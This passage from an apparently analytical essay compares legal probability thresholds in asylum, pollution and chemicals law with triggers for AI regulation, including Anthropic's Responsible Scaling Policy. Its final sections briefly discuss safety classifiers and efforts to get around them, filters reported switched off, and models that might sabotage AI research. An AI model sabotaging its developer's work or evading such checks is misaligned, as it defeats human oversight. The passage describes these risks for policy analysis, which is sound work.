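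The government argued that it made no sense for asylum, the better benefit, to have the lower threshold. The Court replied that meeting this threshold does not entitle anyone to asylum and only allows the government to consider granting it. An AI law could similarly let an agency order more tests if there is a serious possibility that a model is dangerous, and require it to block the model if danger is more likely than not. The low threshold would then cause less over-enforcement, because the agency could decline to order tests that were not worth the burden.

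But because asylum is discretionary, a person with a 30 percent chance of being killed can be refused it and then lawfully deported, since 30 percent is not enough for withholding. A 50 percent threshold makes sense only if letting someone stay unnecessarily is as bad as sending someone to be killed. An AI law with the same structure would have the same gap if the agency were reluctant to use its discretion.

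### Canada and Britain

Canadian refugee law uses the 1951 phrase "serious possibility." Joseph Adjei sought refugee status after leaving Ghana. The immigration board accepted that persecution was possible, but found no "serious possibility" of it and no "substantial grounds for thinking" that it would result. In *Adjei v. Canada (Minister of Employment and Immigration)* (1989), the Federal Court of Appeal set the decision aside. It ruled that the chance of persecution must be more than minimal but need not exceed 50 percent, and that "reasonable chance" and "serious possibility" both express this standard.

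The court rejected "substantial grounds for thinking" because it seemed to suggest a probability. The judges wrote that "serious possibility" might have had the same defect, except that a possibility is clearly less than a probability. Kent's colleague who put "serious possibility" at 80 percent read the phrase differently. Part of the Canadian reasoning also conflicts with what British judges had said in 1971, that they saw no significant difference between the three phrases. The Canadian range is still wide, since a 5 percent risk and a 45 percent risk could both be more than minimal and less than even.

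Britain's test for refugees is a "reasonable degree of likelihood" of persecution. The House of Lords adopted it in 1988, applying what Lord Diplock had said in a 1971 case about returning a fugitive to another country. He had justified a threshold below 50 percent by the gravity of the consequences if a court wrongly expected the person to be safe. In *JCK (s.32 NABA 2022) (Botswana)* (2024), the Upper Tribunal, Britain's specialist immigration appeal court, gave a second reason, that refugees have difficulty proving their claims. This reason is weaker for an AI developer, which can usually run more tests on its own model, and stronger for a regulator without access to the model.

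### Doubtful facts and future risks

Courts that apply a low threshold for future harm must still decide how to treat past events that nobody can prove. In English child protection law, a court predicting harm must ignore unproven suspicions. The Court of Appeal took the opposite approach to British asylum law in *Karanakaran* (2000). It held that officials assessing a future risk must consider everything that might bear on it, including events that probably did not happen. They may disregard an event only if they have no real doubt that it did not occur.

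The difference can decide a case. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the police once arrested an applicant for political activity. The chance of persecution on return is 50 percent if they did and 2 percent if they did not. The overall risk is then about 21 percent (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.02), well above one in ten. Under the child protection approach, a judge would treat the arrest as never having happened and put the risk at 2 percent.

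Parliament changed the asylum test for claims made on or after 28 June 2022. Under section 32 of the *Nationality and Borders Act 2022*, an official first decides, on the balance of probabilities, whether the applicant has a characteristic that could cause a fear of persecution, such as a religion or a political opinion, and whether the applicant is in fact afraid. The official goes on to ask whether there is a "reasonable likelihood" of persecution and of a lack of protection only if both answers are yes. Many people understood this to mean that applicants had to prove past facts, but not future risk, on the balance of probabilities.

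The Upper Tribunal has read the Act more narrowly. In *JCK*, it distinguished being afraid from having told the truth about the past. A truthful applicant may no longer be afraid because the persecutors have lost power, and a terrified one may exaggerate. In *DS v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the tribunal added that even at the first stage, an applicant need not prove each past event on the balance of probabilities. Only the answers to the two questions must meet that standard. An arrest with a 40 percent chance of having happened still counts when the official assesses future risk.

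The first stage can still exclude people in serious danger. If an applicant has a 45 percent chance of belonging to a faith whose members are almost all arrested, the risk of persecution is close to 45 percent, but the claim fails. ILPA and Women for Refugee Women's *Briefing for the House of Lords Committee Stage* (2022) warned on similar grounds that the change would wrongly deny protection to people at genuine risk. A stricter first stage does let officials reject an invented identity without having to assess conditions in another country. For AI, a stricter first stage would make sense if the first question were easy to answer reliably, such as how much computing power a developer used, but less sense if it were whether the model has a dangerous capability, because that is often the main uncertainty.

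A test that combines two standards is also difficult to apply. In *KG (Ethiopia) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the lower tribunal's judge had explained "a reasonable degree of likelihood" as "more likely than not", which is the civil standard. The Upper Tribunal upheld the result only because the judge had disbelieved the applicant so completely that the correct standard would have made no difference. In another appeal, the Upper Tribunal (2026) found that a judge had applied the civil standard to the whole claim.

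Some of these mistakes predate the new test. In *MAH (Egypt) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2023), the Court of Appeal found that a tribunal had in substance demanded too much proof. In all three cases the judge applied a standard too close to the civil one. This does not show that judges usually err in this direction, because refused applicants brought the appeals and had no reason to complain about a standard that was too low.

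### Attaching numbers to words

Experiments have found a similar drift towards the middle among ordinary readers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 percent and "very unlikely" as one below 10 percent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers what probabilities sentences from its reports conveyed. Their answers were generally closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, even when the volunteers could consult its definitions. Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2014 study of 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages.

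If officials read AI laws this way, a phrase meant to set a low threshold would in practice set a higher one, and the duty would cover fewer dangerous models. But the volunteers were members of the public reading isolated sentences, whereas a judge hears arguments about what a phrase means and can look up earlier cases.

Legal training does not remove the problem. American judges' answers on reasonable suspicion varied widely. The judges agreed much more closely on preponderance of the evidence, probably because "more probable than not" means a probability above 50 percent.

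US intelligence agencies eventually adopted an approach much like Kent's. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets out seven ranges of probability, each with approved terms. The table compares some of these ranges with Kent's chart and the IPCC's scale.

| Term | Kent | Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 87–99% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
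| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |

A 60 percent chance is "likely" under the directive but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale. An AI law that borrowed "likely" from technical experts would therefore need to specify which experts' definition applies. None of the three scales gives a range for "serious possibility".

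Defining a probability term helps much more when the numbers appear beside it, though many readers still misinterpret it. Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested the directive's terms on 924 people online. Readers' interpretations matched the directive 32 percent of the time with no definitions, and 66 percent of the time when the range followed the term in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Putting the definitions in a table one click away, or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, brought no substantial improvement.

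The directive also tells analysts not to state a probability and their confidence in it in the same sentence, but legal triggers often combine the two. Kent had noticed a related problem with the phrase "we believe it is likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each meant 75 percent, together they would mean only about 56 percent. A law that covers models where there is "reason to believe" that harm is "likely" is open to the same confusion.

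### Drafting a "serious possibility" trigger

A drafter who uses the phrase in an AI law should put a number in the same sentence, as in "a serious possibility (at least 5 percent)". The number should be a minimum, not a range, because a range's upper limit would exempt the most dangerous models. It should also depend on the duty it triggers. With the invented costs used earlier, a 5 percent chance would justify extra safeguards but would be far too low to justify a permanent ban on release.

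The percentage must refer to a specific event and period. The 1951 estimate at least did this, since it concerned an attack on Yugoslavia during that year. For AI, a 5 percent chance that a model has a dangerous capability is very different from a 5 percent chance that somebody will use the model to kill 50 people within a year. If only one in a hundred models with the capability would lead to such an attack, a 5 percent chance of the capability corresponds to a 0.05 percent chance of the attack.

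The clause should also state which facts the regulator must prove before it estimates the risk, and whether findings that fall short of proof still count. The asylum approach would let a regulator give an ambiguous result, such as the one from the trial with 40 volunteers, whatever weight it deserved. This approach seems better for deciding whether to order another trial, because the order is meant to resolve the doubt.

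Sometimes nobody will be able to defend a particular percentage for how likely a danger is. Kent would have called such a danger "possible" and told policymakers to prepare for it, but a court has to decide whether the duty applies. The drafter therefore has to say whether the developer or the regulator loses in such cases.

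## Leaded petrol, benzene and untested chemicals

Pollution and workplace laws require an agency to estimate the harm a product will do to a whole population. That is closer to a regulator's position with a new AI model than a refugee case is, where a judge estimates the danger to one person. US agencies have worked under triggers of this kind since 1970, and companies have challenged many of the resulting rules in court. Besides using different probability words, these laws differ in whether the agency must weigh costs and how closely judges must examine its evidence.

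### Lead in petrol

From 1923, refiners added lead compounds to petrol to stop engines from knocking. The 1970 version of the Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973, the EPA ordered refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, and other manufacturers and refiners challenged the rule.

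Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in large doses, and the EPA estimated that cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. The two sides disagreed about whether airborne lead added enough to what people already absorbed from food and old paint to harm them. The evidence was mixed. Researchers who compared seven cities found no significant correlation between the lead in a city's air and the lead in its residents' blood, but within each metropolitan area, people in the city had more lead in their blood than people in the suburbs. In another study, women living 3.7 metres from a main road had about a third more lead in their blood than women living 38 metres or more away. When prisoners volunteered to live in a chamber with about twice the lead of the most polluted city air, their blood lead nearly doubled in 18 weeks.

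Ethyl argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm, or at least proof that harm was probable. The D.C. Circuit rejected both readings, five votes to four, in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town even if it misses. Danger, on his account, depends on both probability and severity, so a small risk of a great harm can be as dangerous as a large risk of a lesser one. The risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided".

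This agrees with the formula for the right level of certainty, in which, for a duty of fixed cost, doubling the harm it would prevent halves the required probability. Wright's rule leaves out the cost, but he did consider how severe the remedy was, noting that the EPA had ordered a gradual reduction and not a ban. In an earlier case about asbestos-like fibres in Lake Superior, another court had acted on an unproved medical theory about cancer, but had given the mining company a reasonable time to stop dumping. Wright also said that some disasters are so improbable that an agency need hardly consider them, and that even certain harm may be too trivial to regulate.

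The same Act set a stricter trigger for a heavier duty. The EPA could set national air quality standards only for a pollutant with an "adverse effect" on health, which Wright read as requiring proof of actual harm. Once the EPA listed a pollutant under that section, every state had to meet the health standard on a fixed timetable, and cost and technical difficulty were secondary.

Judge Malcolm Wilkey, writing for three of the four dissenters, treated the dispute over the legal standard as largely semantic and attacked the evidence, calling the rule "a blind stab through a curtain of ignorance". Every other federal department that the EPA had asked about its early health reports had criticised them. The EPA then issued a third report on the same day as the final rule, relying on studies that outsiders had little chance to examine. The agency dismissed the comparison between cities because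 diets vary from city to city, but accepted comparisons between cities and their suburbs, even though diets vary between those too.

Wilkey also rejected the idea that an agency could assess a risk without proving facts. He argued that the best evidence that a product will do harm is harm it has already done, and drivers had been burning leaded petrol for fifty years. This argument is strong for an old product, weaker for harms that appear only after a lifetime of exposure, and very weak for an AI model that nobody has used yet. The fourth dissenter, Judge George MacKinnon, accepted that the law was precautionary but wanted a firmer factual basis, and would have sent the rule back to the EPA for more work.

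Congress sided with the majority in 1977, when it replaced "will endanger" with "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger". It also put the new phrase into the section on national standards that Wright had read as requiring actual harm. Later evidence also supported the EPA. In a national health survey, average blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as the use of lead in petrol declined.

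The 1973 rule survived under the older, stricter-sounding phrase "will endanger" because five judges accepted a reasonable inference from incomplete data. They applied a lenient test, under which a court overturns a rule only if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and they gave great weight to the EPA's reading of the phrase. Since *Loper Bright*, an agency can no longer count on courts to defer to its reading of a statute, so an AI regulator that wants to act on risk short of proven harm would need Congress to write that power into the law, as it did in 1977.

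### The climate finding and its repeal

In 2009, the EPA concluded that greenhouse gases "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" public health and welfare. This *endangerment finding* required the agency to limit emissions from new cars. Industry groups argued that the EPA should have put a number on the risk, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed and upheld the finding in 2012.

The EPA proposed repealing the finding in July 2025 and repealed it in February 2026. The proposal disputed both the science and the law, but the final repeal was based on the law. The EPA now reads the relevant section as covering only pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure, which excludes global warming, however probable or severe. Health and environmental groups have challenged the repeal in court.

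Congress did not change the probability wording between 2009 and 2026. The EPA changed its reading of a different part of the trigger, the fact at issue. A low probability threshold therefore gives a willing regulator room to act but does little to compel an unwilling one. An AI law with a low threshold could fail in the same way if it left the regulator free to define "catastrophic" harm narrowly. Deadlines and lawsuits can do more to compel action. The EPA issued its lead rule in 1973 because an environmental group had obtained a court order requiring a decision within 30 days.

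### Benzene at work

Benzene, a solvent and a component of petrol, causes leukaemia. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the amount allowed in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that no level of exposure to a carcinogen is known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could feasibly achieve. OSHA did not estimate how many workers would die at 10 parts per million. An industry witness calculated that the cut would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years.

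The Supreme Court struck the limit down in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Four justices, led by John Paul Stevens, held that OSHA must find a "significant risk" in the workplace before setting a limit. A fifth, William Rehnquist, voted with them because he thought Congress had given the agency too much power. To illustrate, Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant and act to reduce it.

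OSHA also carried the burden of showing that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million "more likely than not" presented a significant risk. English child protection law has the same two-stage structure.

Like other two-stage tests, this one can leave a large but less certain danger unregulated. If "significant" means a risk of at least one in a thousand, OSHA could not act on a chemical with a 40 percent chance of killing one worker in a hundred and a 60 percent chance of being harmless. Stevens left OSHA a way round this by not requiring anything close to scientific certainty and by letting it choose cautious assumptions when interpreting data on carcinogens, so that its errors would tend towards overprotecting workers.

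In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice Stevens reasoned that OSHA could otherwise impose enormous costs on industry for little or no visible benefit, simply because a substance was a suspected carcinogen. Justice Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, accused the plurality of ignoring the plain meaning of the law and substituting its own view of good policy. His practical objection was that scientists often cannot measure a risk at low doses, so workers would bear the whole burden of the uncertainty if OSHA had to measure the risk before acting.

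OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987. By then it had estimated that 45 years of exposure at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, nearly a hundred times the risk in Stevens's second illustration. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that exposures above the new limit from 1978 to 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths.

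The wording is responsible for at most some of those deaths, because the Supreme Court had left OSHA free to restore the limit as soon as it could show a significant risk, and the agency took seven years to do so. A legal duty to weigh costs against benefits cannot explain the delay either, because the Court ruled in 1981, in a case about cotton dust, that the workplace safety law imposes no such duty for toxic substances. The significant-risk requirement mattered in 1980 because OSHA had relied on the absence of a known safe level and had no risk estimate to offer instead.

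The requirement did not apply equally to every duty. After the benzene decision, OSHA found too little evidence of significant risk from dust in cottonseed oil mills to justify a limit on exposure. But medical experts agreed that the dust had some biological effect. According to a Department of Justice brief, they unanimously recommended medical checks for the workers, partly to gather better evidence. OSHA required the checks, and the D.C. Circuit upheld them. The equivalent for an AI model with ambiguous test results would be a duty to monitor how people use it.

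### Two triggers in one chemicals law

In the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, Congress deliberately set different thresholds for different duties. The EPA could order companies to test a chemical if it "may present an unreasonable risk". To restrict or ban a chemical already on the market, the EPA needed a reasonable basis to conclude that it "presents or will present" such a risk.

Manufacturers of 2-ethylhexanoic acid, an industrial chemical, argued that the EPA could not even order testing unless it showed that an unreasonable risk was more probable than not. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), the D.C. Circuit held that the EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that the chemical was toxic enough, and people's exposure to it high enough, to create an unreasonable risk. The EPA could infer exposure from how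 companies made and used the chemical. Companies could defeat that inference only with evidence that reduced the probability of exposure to mere speculation.

That is about as low as a probability threshold can go while still excluding something. A low threshold suits a requirement to test chemicals, because a standard of "more probable than not" would have limited the EPA mainly to ordering tests on chemicals it already had good reason to think dangerous.

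Yet the EPA ordered few tests. In 1983 GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reported that the agency preferred negotiating voluntary tests with industry to issuing formal rules. GAO found in 2005 that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. It had restricted five, including PCBs, a group of chemicals that Congress had banned in the Act itself.

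The process for ordering tests hindered the EPA more than the word "may" did. The EPA had to issue a separate regulation for each set of tests, and it needed some evidence of toxicity and exposure before it could order companies to produce more. Companies could then challenge the order in court. In July 1983, the EPA proposed tests on mesityl oxide, a solvent, estimated to cost $1.9 million to $2.8 million. Four years later, the Fifth Circuit (1987), a federal appeals court, put the order on hold because the two sides disagreed about whether use of the chemical was rising or falling.

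The Act also had a testing trigger with no probability word. It covered chemicals that companies produced in "substantial" quantities and that reached the environment or people in substantial amounts. After a court asked what "substantial" meant, the EPA published figures in 1993, including production of a million pounds a year and exposure of 1,000 workers. These figures serve the same purpose as a computing-power threshold in an AI law. They are easy to apply, but they cover harmless chemicals made in bulk and miss dangerous ones made in small amounts.

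### The failed asbestos ban

Asbestos should have been an easy case for the stricter trigger. The EPA reviewed more than a hundred studies, concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure, and in 1989 banned almost all products containing it. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The court accepted that asbestos is toxic, but the Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection, and the agency had compared a complete ban only with taking no further action. It had not calculated how many lives labels or tighter workplace controls would save, and it had ignored the dangers of substitutes, some of which were known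 carcinogens. It had also counted lives saved only up to 2000, then used the uncounted later ones to justify some very high costs. The ban on asbestos pipe, for example, would have cost between $43 million and $76 million for each life counted.

The four main cases differ in several ways at once:

| Trigger | Duty | Role of costs | Judicial review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Will endanger" (lead) | Gradual reduction | Consider other feasible methods | Lenient | Upheld, 5–4 |
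| "Significant risk" (benzene) | Lower exposure limit | Limit must be feasible | Stricter | Struck down |
| "May present" (2-ethylhexanoic acid) | Testing | Part of what makes a risk "unreasonable" | Stricter | Upheld |
| "Presents or will present" (asbestos) | Ban | Weigh costs and choose the least burdensome rule | Stricter | Mostly struck down |

The EPA lost the asbestos case over its choice of remedy. The judges did not doubt that asbestos causes cancer, so wording that required a lower probability of harm would not have saved the ban. In the benzene case, by contrast, OSHA lost because it had not shown how large the risk was.

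Using the EPA's internal records, Rothschild (2023) argues in *Unreasonable Risk* that many environmental groups and members of Congress were wrong to blame the asbestos defeat on the duty to weigh costs. The White House budget office delayed the ban for years after lobbying by the asbestos industry. EPA officials then ignored risks to the general population, assumed that protective equipment would shield workers, and refused to put a money value on the lives saved. Rothschild argues that the officials could have used the methods of the time to show that the benefits exceeded the costs.

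That argument is persuasive about the 1989 rule, but the decision still had a lasting effect. The EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under the same section until Congress amended the Act in 2016. Agency officials told Congress that the court had set an unrealistically high standard. A regulator that expects to lose in court may stop making rules, even if a better-prepared rule would be upheld.

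Under the 2016 amendments, the EPA decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering costs, and considers them only when choosing how to respond. Congress also removed the "least burdensome" requirement and allowed the EPA to order tests needed for a risk evaluation without first finding that the chemical "may present" a risk. In 2024, the EPA used the amended law to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported.

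Rothschild thinks the reform did not address the real weakness. During the first Trump administration, the EPA avoided finding unreasonable risks by leaving out exposures that other laws covered. As part of the bargain in Congress, a finding that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk can also override state restrictions on it. Rothschild would have preferred the European approach, which requires industry to show that a chemical's benefits outweigh its harms.

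### The cost of acting on weak evidence

Low thresholds can also fail. A 1958 US law prohibited any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, at any dose. After saccharin caused bladder tumours in rats, the Food and Drug Administration proposed in 1977 to ban it, though it was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that the tumours arose through a process that does not occur in humans, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. The law's wording was at fault because it made a result in rats conclusive and did not let the agency consider how likely an additive was to harm people.

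In 1995, Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared about 500 life-saving measures. The median cost of saving one year of life was $19,000 for medical care and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances. This suggests that money spent on controlling toxic substances could often have saved more lives elsewhere, although the comparison included measures that governments had considered and never adopted. A high cost also does not show that the trigger was too low. With asbestos pipe, the danger was well established, and the cost per life saved was high because the ban would have saved so few people. A duty to weigh costs would address that problem more directly than a stricter probability word.

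The 2016 amendments created a clearer test of low thresholds. Previously, a company that wanted to sell a new chemical notified the EPA and could usually go ahead after 90 days if the agency did nothing. Now the EPA must decide first, and it can allow the chemical onto the market without restrictions only if it finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". This rule-out wording prevents an overworked agency from approving a dangerous chemical by default.

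It also delays harmless chemicals. GAO found that, from 2017 to 2022, the EPA typically completed fewer than 10 percent of its reviews within 90 days. Staff shortages explain part of the delay, but under the old rule they would have let chemicals through instead. The delay can increase risk if a new chemical is safer than the one it would replace. An AI law that kept models off the market until a regulator had ruled out a danger would have the same problem, unless it funded enough evaluators or allowed a limited release after a deadline.

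## Anthropic's "cannot rule out" test

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied rule-out wording from its Responsible Scaling Policy to one of them in May 2025. Anthropic first published the policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the policy as the first safety framework of its kind and counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The policy is voluntary. Anthropic writes it, decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and can change the threshold.

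### From fixed tests to "sufficiently far"

The 2023 version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model reached level 3 if access to it "would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" compared with the tools people already had, or if it could act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic's board approved particular tests in advance. These had to give warning when a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) short of the dangerous level.

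That buffer was the most exact part of the policy, but Anthropic could not make it work. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had used rough predictions instead.

Version 2.0, of October 2024, dropped the fixed tests. Anthropic reasoned that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or flag models well short of the real threshold. It now had to make an "affirmative case" that a model was "sufficiently far" from each capability threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model met this standard. The policy did not say how far was sufficient or how sure they had to be.

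The stricter safeguards applied even when a result was ambiguous. As Anthropic later summarised the rule, they covered a model that had reached a threshold and also one that the company had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below it.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. To keep it under the existing ASL-2 safeguards, the company had to rule out that the model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

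The most important evidence came from a trial described in the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Outside experts graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
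|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk and a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, so on a literal reading it passed. But each group had only about eight to ten people, and if the internet-only group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the ratio would have been about 2.9. The trial also measured how well people planned, not whether they could carry out the plan in a laboratory. Anthropic decided the result was too close to the limit to rule the capability out.

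Anthropic announced that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 safeguards, and later called its decision to apply them precautionary. A rule for models "shown to" help amateurs would have imposed no new duty based on the same trial. Claude Sonnet 4, released on the same day with a lower score, stayed under ASL-2.

For Opus 4, Anthropic therefore had to run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous ones. It had to keep looking for ways around them, partly by paying outsiders who found any. It had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft by sophisticated non-state groups. It also had to do a further assessment to confirm that the model did not need even stricter safeguards, and it ruled out that need.

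These duties were a fairly light burden for most users, because the blocking covered only a narrow range of weapons-related tasks. By the earlier formula, a safeguard that imposes a small burden and guards against a very large harm is worth requiring even at a low probability, so rule-out wording gave a sensible result here even if Opus 4 was harmless. The safeguards were also nearly ready. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had started work on them when its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them.

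Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that amateurs were far more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a public model than through an employee who stole the weights. That is plausible for this threat, but Anthropic was loosening a standard it was about to have to meet.

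The other concerns performance, since a cautious trigger prevents little harm if the safeguards it calls for are not running. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026 and downgraded a verdict it had given in February.

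### A survey of sixteen people

By early 2026, Anthropic was finding it much harder to rule out that its models had crossed its capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. A model with this ability might speed up the development of more dangerous ones, and it could sabotage the research if it had harmful aims of its own. Once a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to publish a case identifying such risks and explaining how it had reduced them.

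In February, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most automated tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to distinguish a model just below the threshold from one above it. According to the system card, Anthropic based this decision mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The card described a similar problem in biology, where the model was beginning to pass the easier tests that Anthropic had used to rule out its next threshold.

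The sixteen "no" answers show what the respondents believed, and the respondents worked for Anthropic, which would have to bear the consequences of a yes. METR (2026) reviewed the argument as Anthropic presented it in that month's Risk Report, a new type of publication on the dangers of its models, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

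METR nevertheless agreed with that conclusion. By the time of its review in May, METR had results from its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating research in an important field. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic had not shown that it was, and rule-out wording is meant to count that as a failure.

Anthropic responded by performing the duty without settling the question. Since the release of Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than that one, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a good way to deal with doubt when the duty is only to write a report, but it would not have worked for a duty to stop development.

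### The 2026 rewrite

Two weeks after the determination on Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the whole structure. It swapped the entry-level researcher threshold for one covering models that could fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic would judge this by whether a model could compress two years of earlier AI progress into one.

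The rewrite also changed what happens when the evidence is unclear, as the wording for AI research shows.

| Version | Capability or effect | When the threshold counts as reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | Fully automate entry-level AI research | Unless Anthropic determines that the model is sufficiently far below |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | If Anthropic determines that a model could do this |
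| 3.4 (July 2026) | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | If Anthropic determines that either is so; it may "observe or expect" the doubling |

A failure to reach a decision triggered the safeguards under the 2025 wording but leaves the threshold unmet under the 2026 wording. Weaker evidence can suffice under the new wording, since a forecast can establish the doubling and it need only be "plausible" that automation caused much of it. But the new wording is closer to proof-of-danger wording because someone at Anthropic has to make a positive finding.

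Part of the old approach remains at a later stage. For each threshold, Version 3.0 recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely. For AI systems that might sabotage their developer's work, the requirement starts once sabotage is "plausible". The argument may at first be simple and rest on what the model cannot do, but it has to become more thorough as the risk "becomes harder to rule out". This gradual increase is better than a single cutoff because developers have to do little while the danger is remote.

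However, Anthropic no longer promises to meet all of these recommendations. Its 2024 policy kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay, but the promise depends on its competitors. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make the strong argument. It will also delay if it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, until its own precautions are at least as good. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. If it doesn't know, it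 has no duty to delay, whereas in 2024 doubt about a model counted in favour of safeguards.

Anthropic's main reason is that one company cannot control the total risk. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this had not yet happened. In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) also cited thresholds that had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. It had helped support a large laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear.

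GovAI judged that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice. That is fair, but a commitment that Anthropic means to keep only if its rivals are also careful is worth much less to the public. GovAI also thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted.

### Rewording the thresholds

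Anthropic kept editing the thresholds after the rewrite. In February, the more serious biological threshold covered models that could "significantly help" teams, such as moderately resourced groups with expert support, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. A May revision instead covered models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, meaning that a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. But the revision also lowered the harm requirement, so the weapon now needs only the potential to do as much harm as COVID-19.

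So the revision raised the level of help required and lowered the level of harm. Anthropic said the new wording tracked the danger better. The threshold became easier or harder to reach depending on the model. For example, a model that greatly helped a team without replacing a specialist could have met the old test but would not meet the new one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) changed the AI research threshold again on 8 July. The threshold now compares the pace of progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. If computing power and better algorithms together normally improve models ninefold in a year, doubling that pace means two ninefold improvements in a year, or 81-fold. The threshold also requires that even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend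 continues. It would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much.

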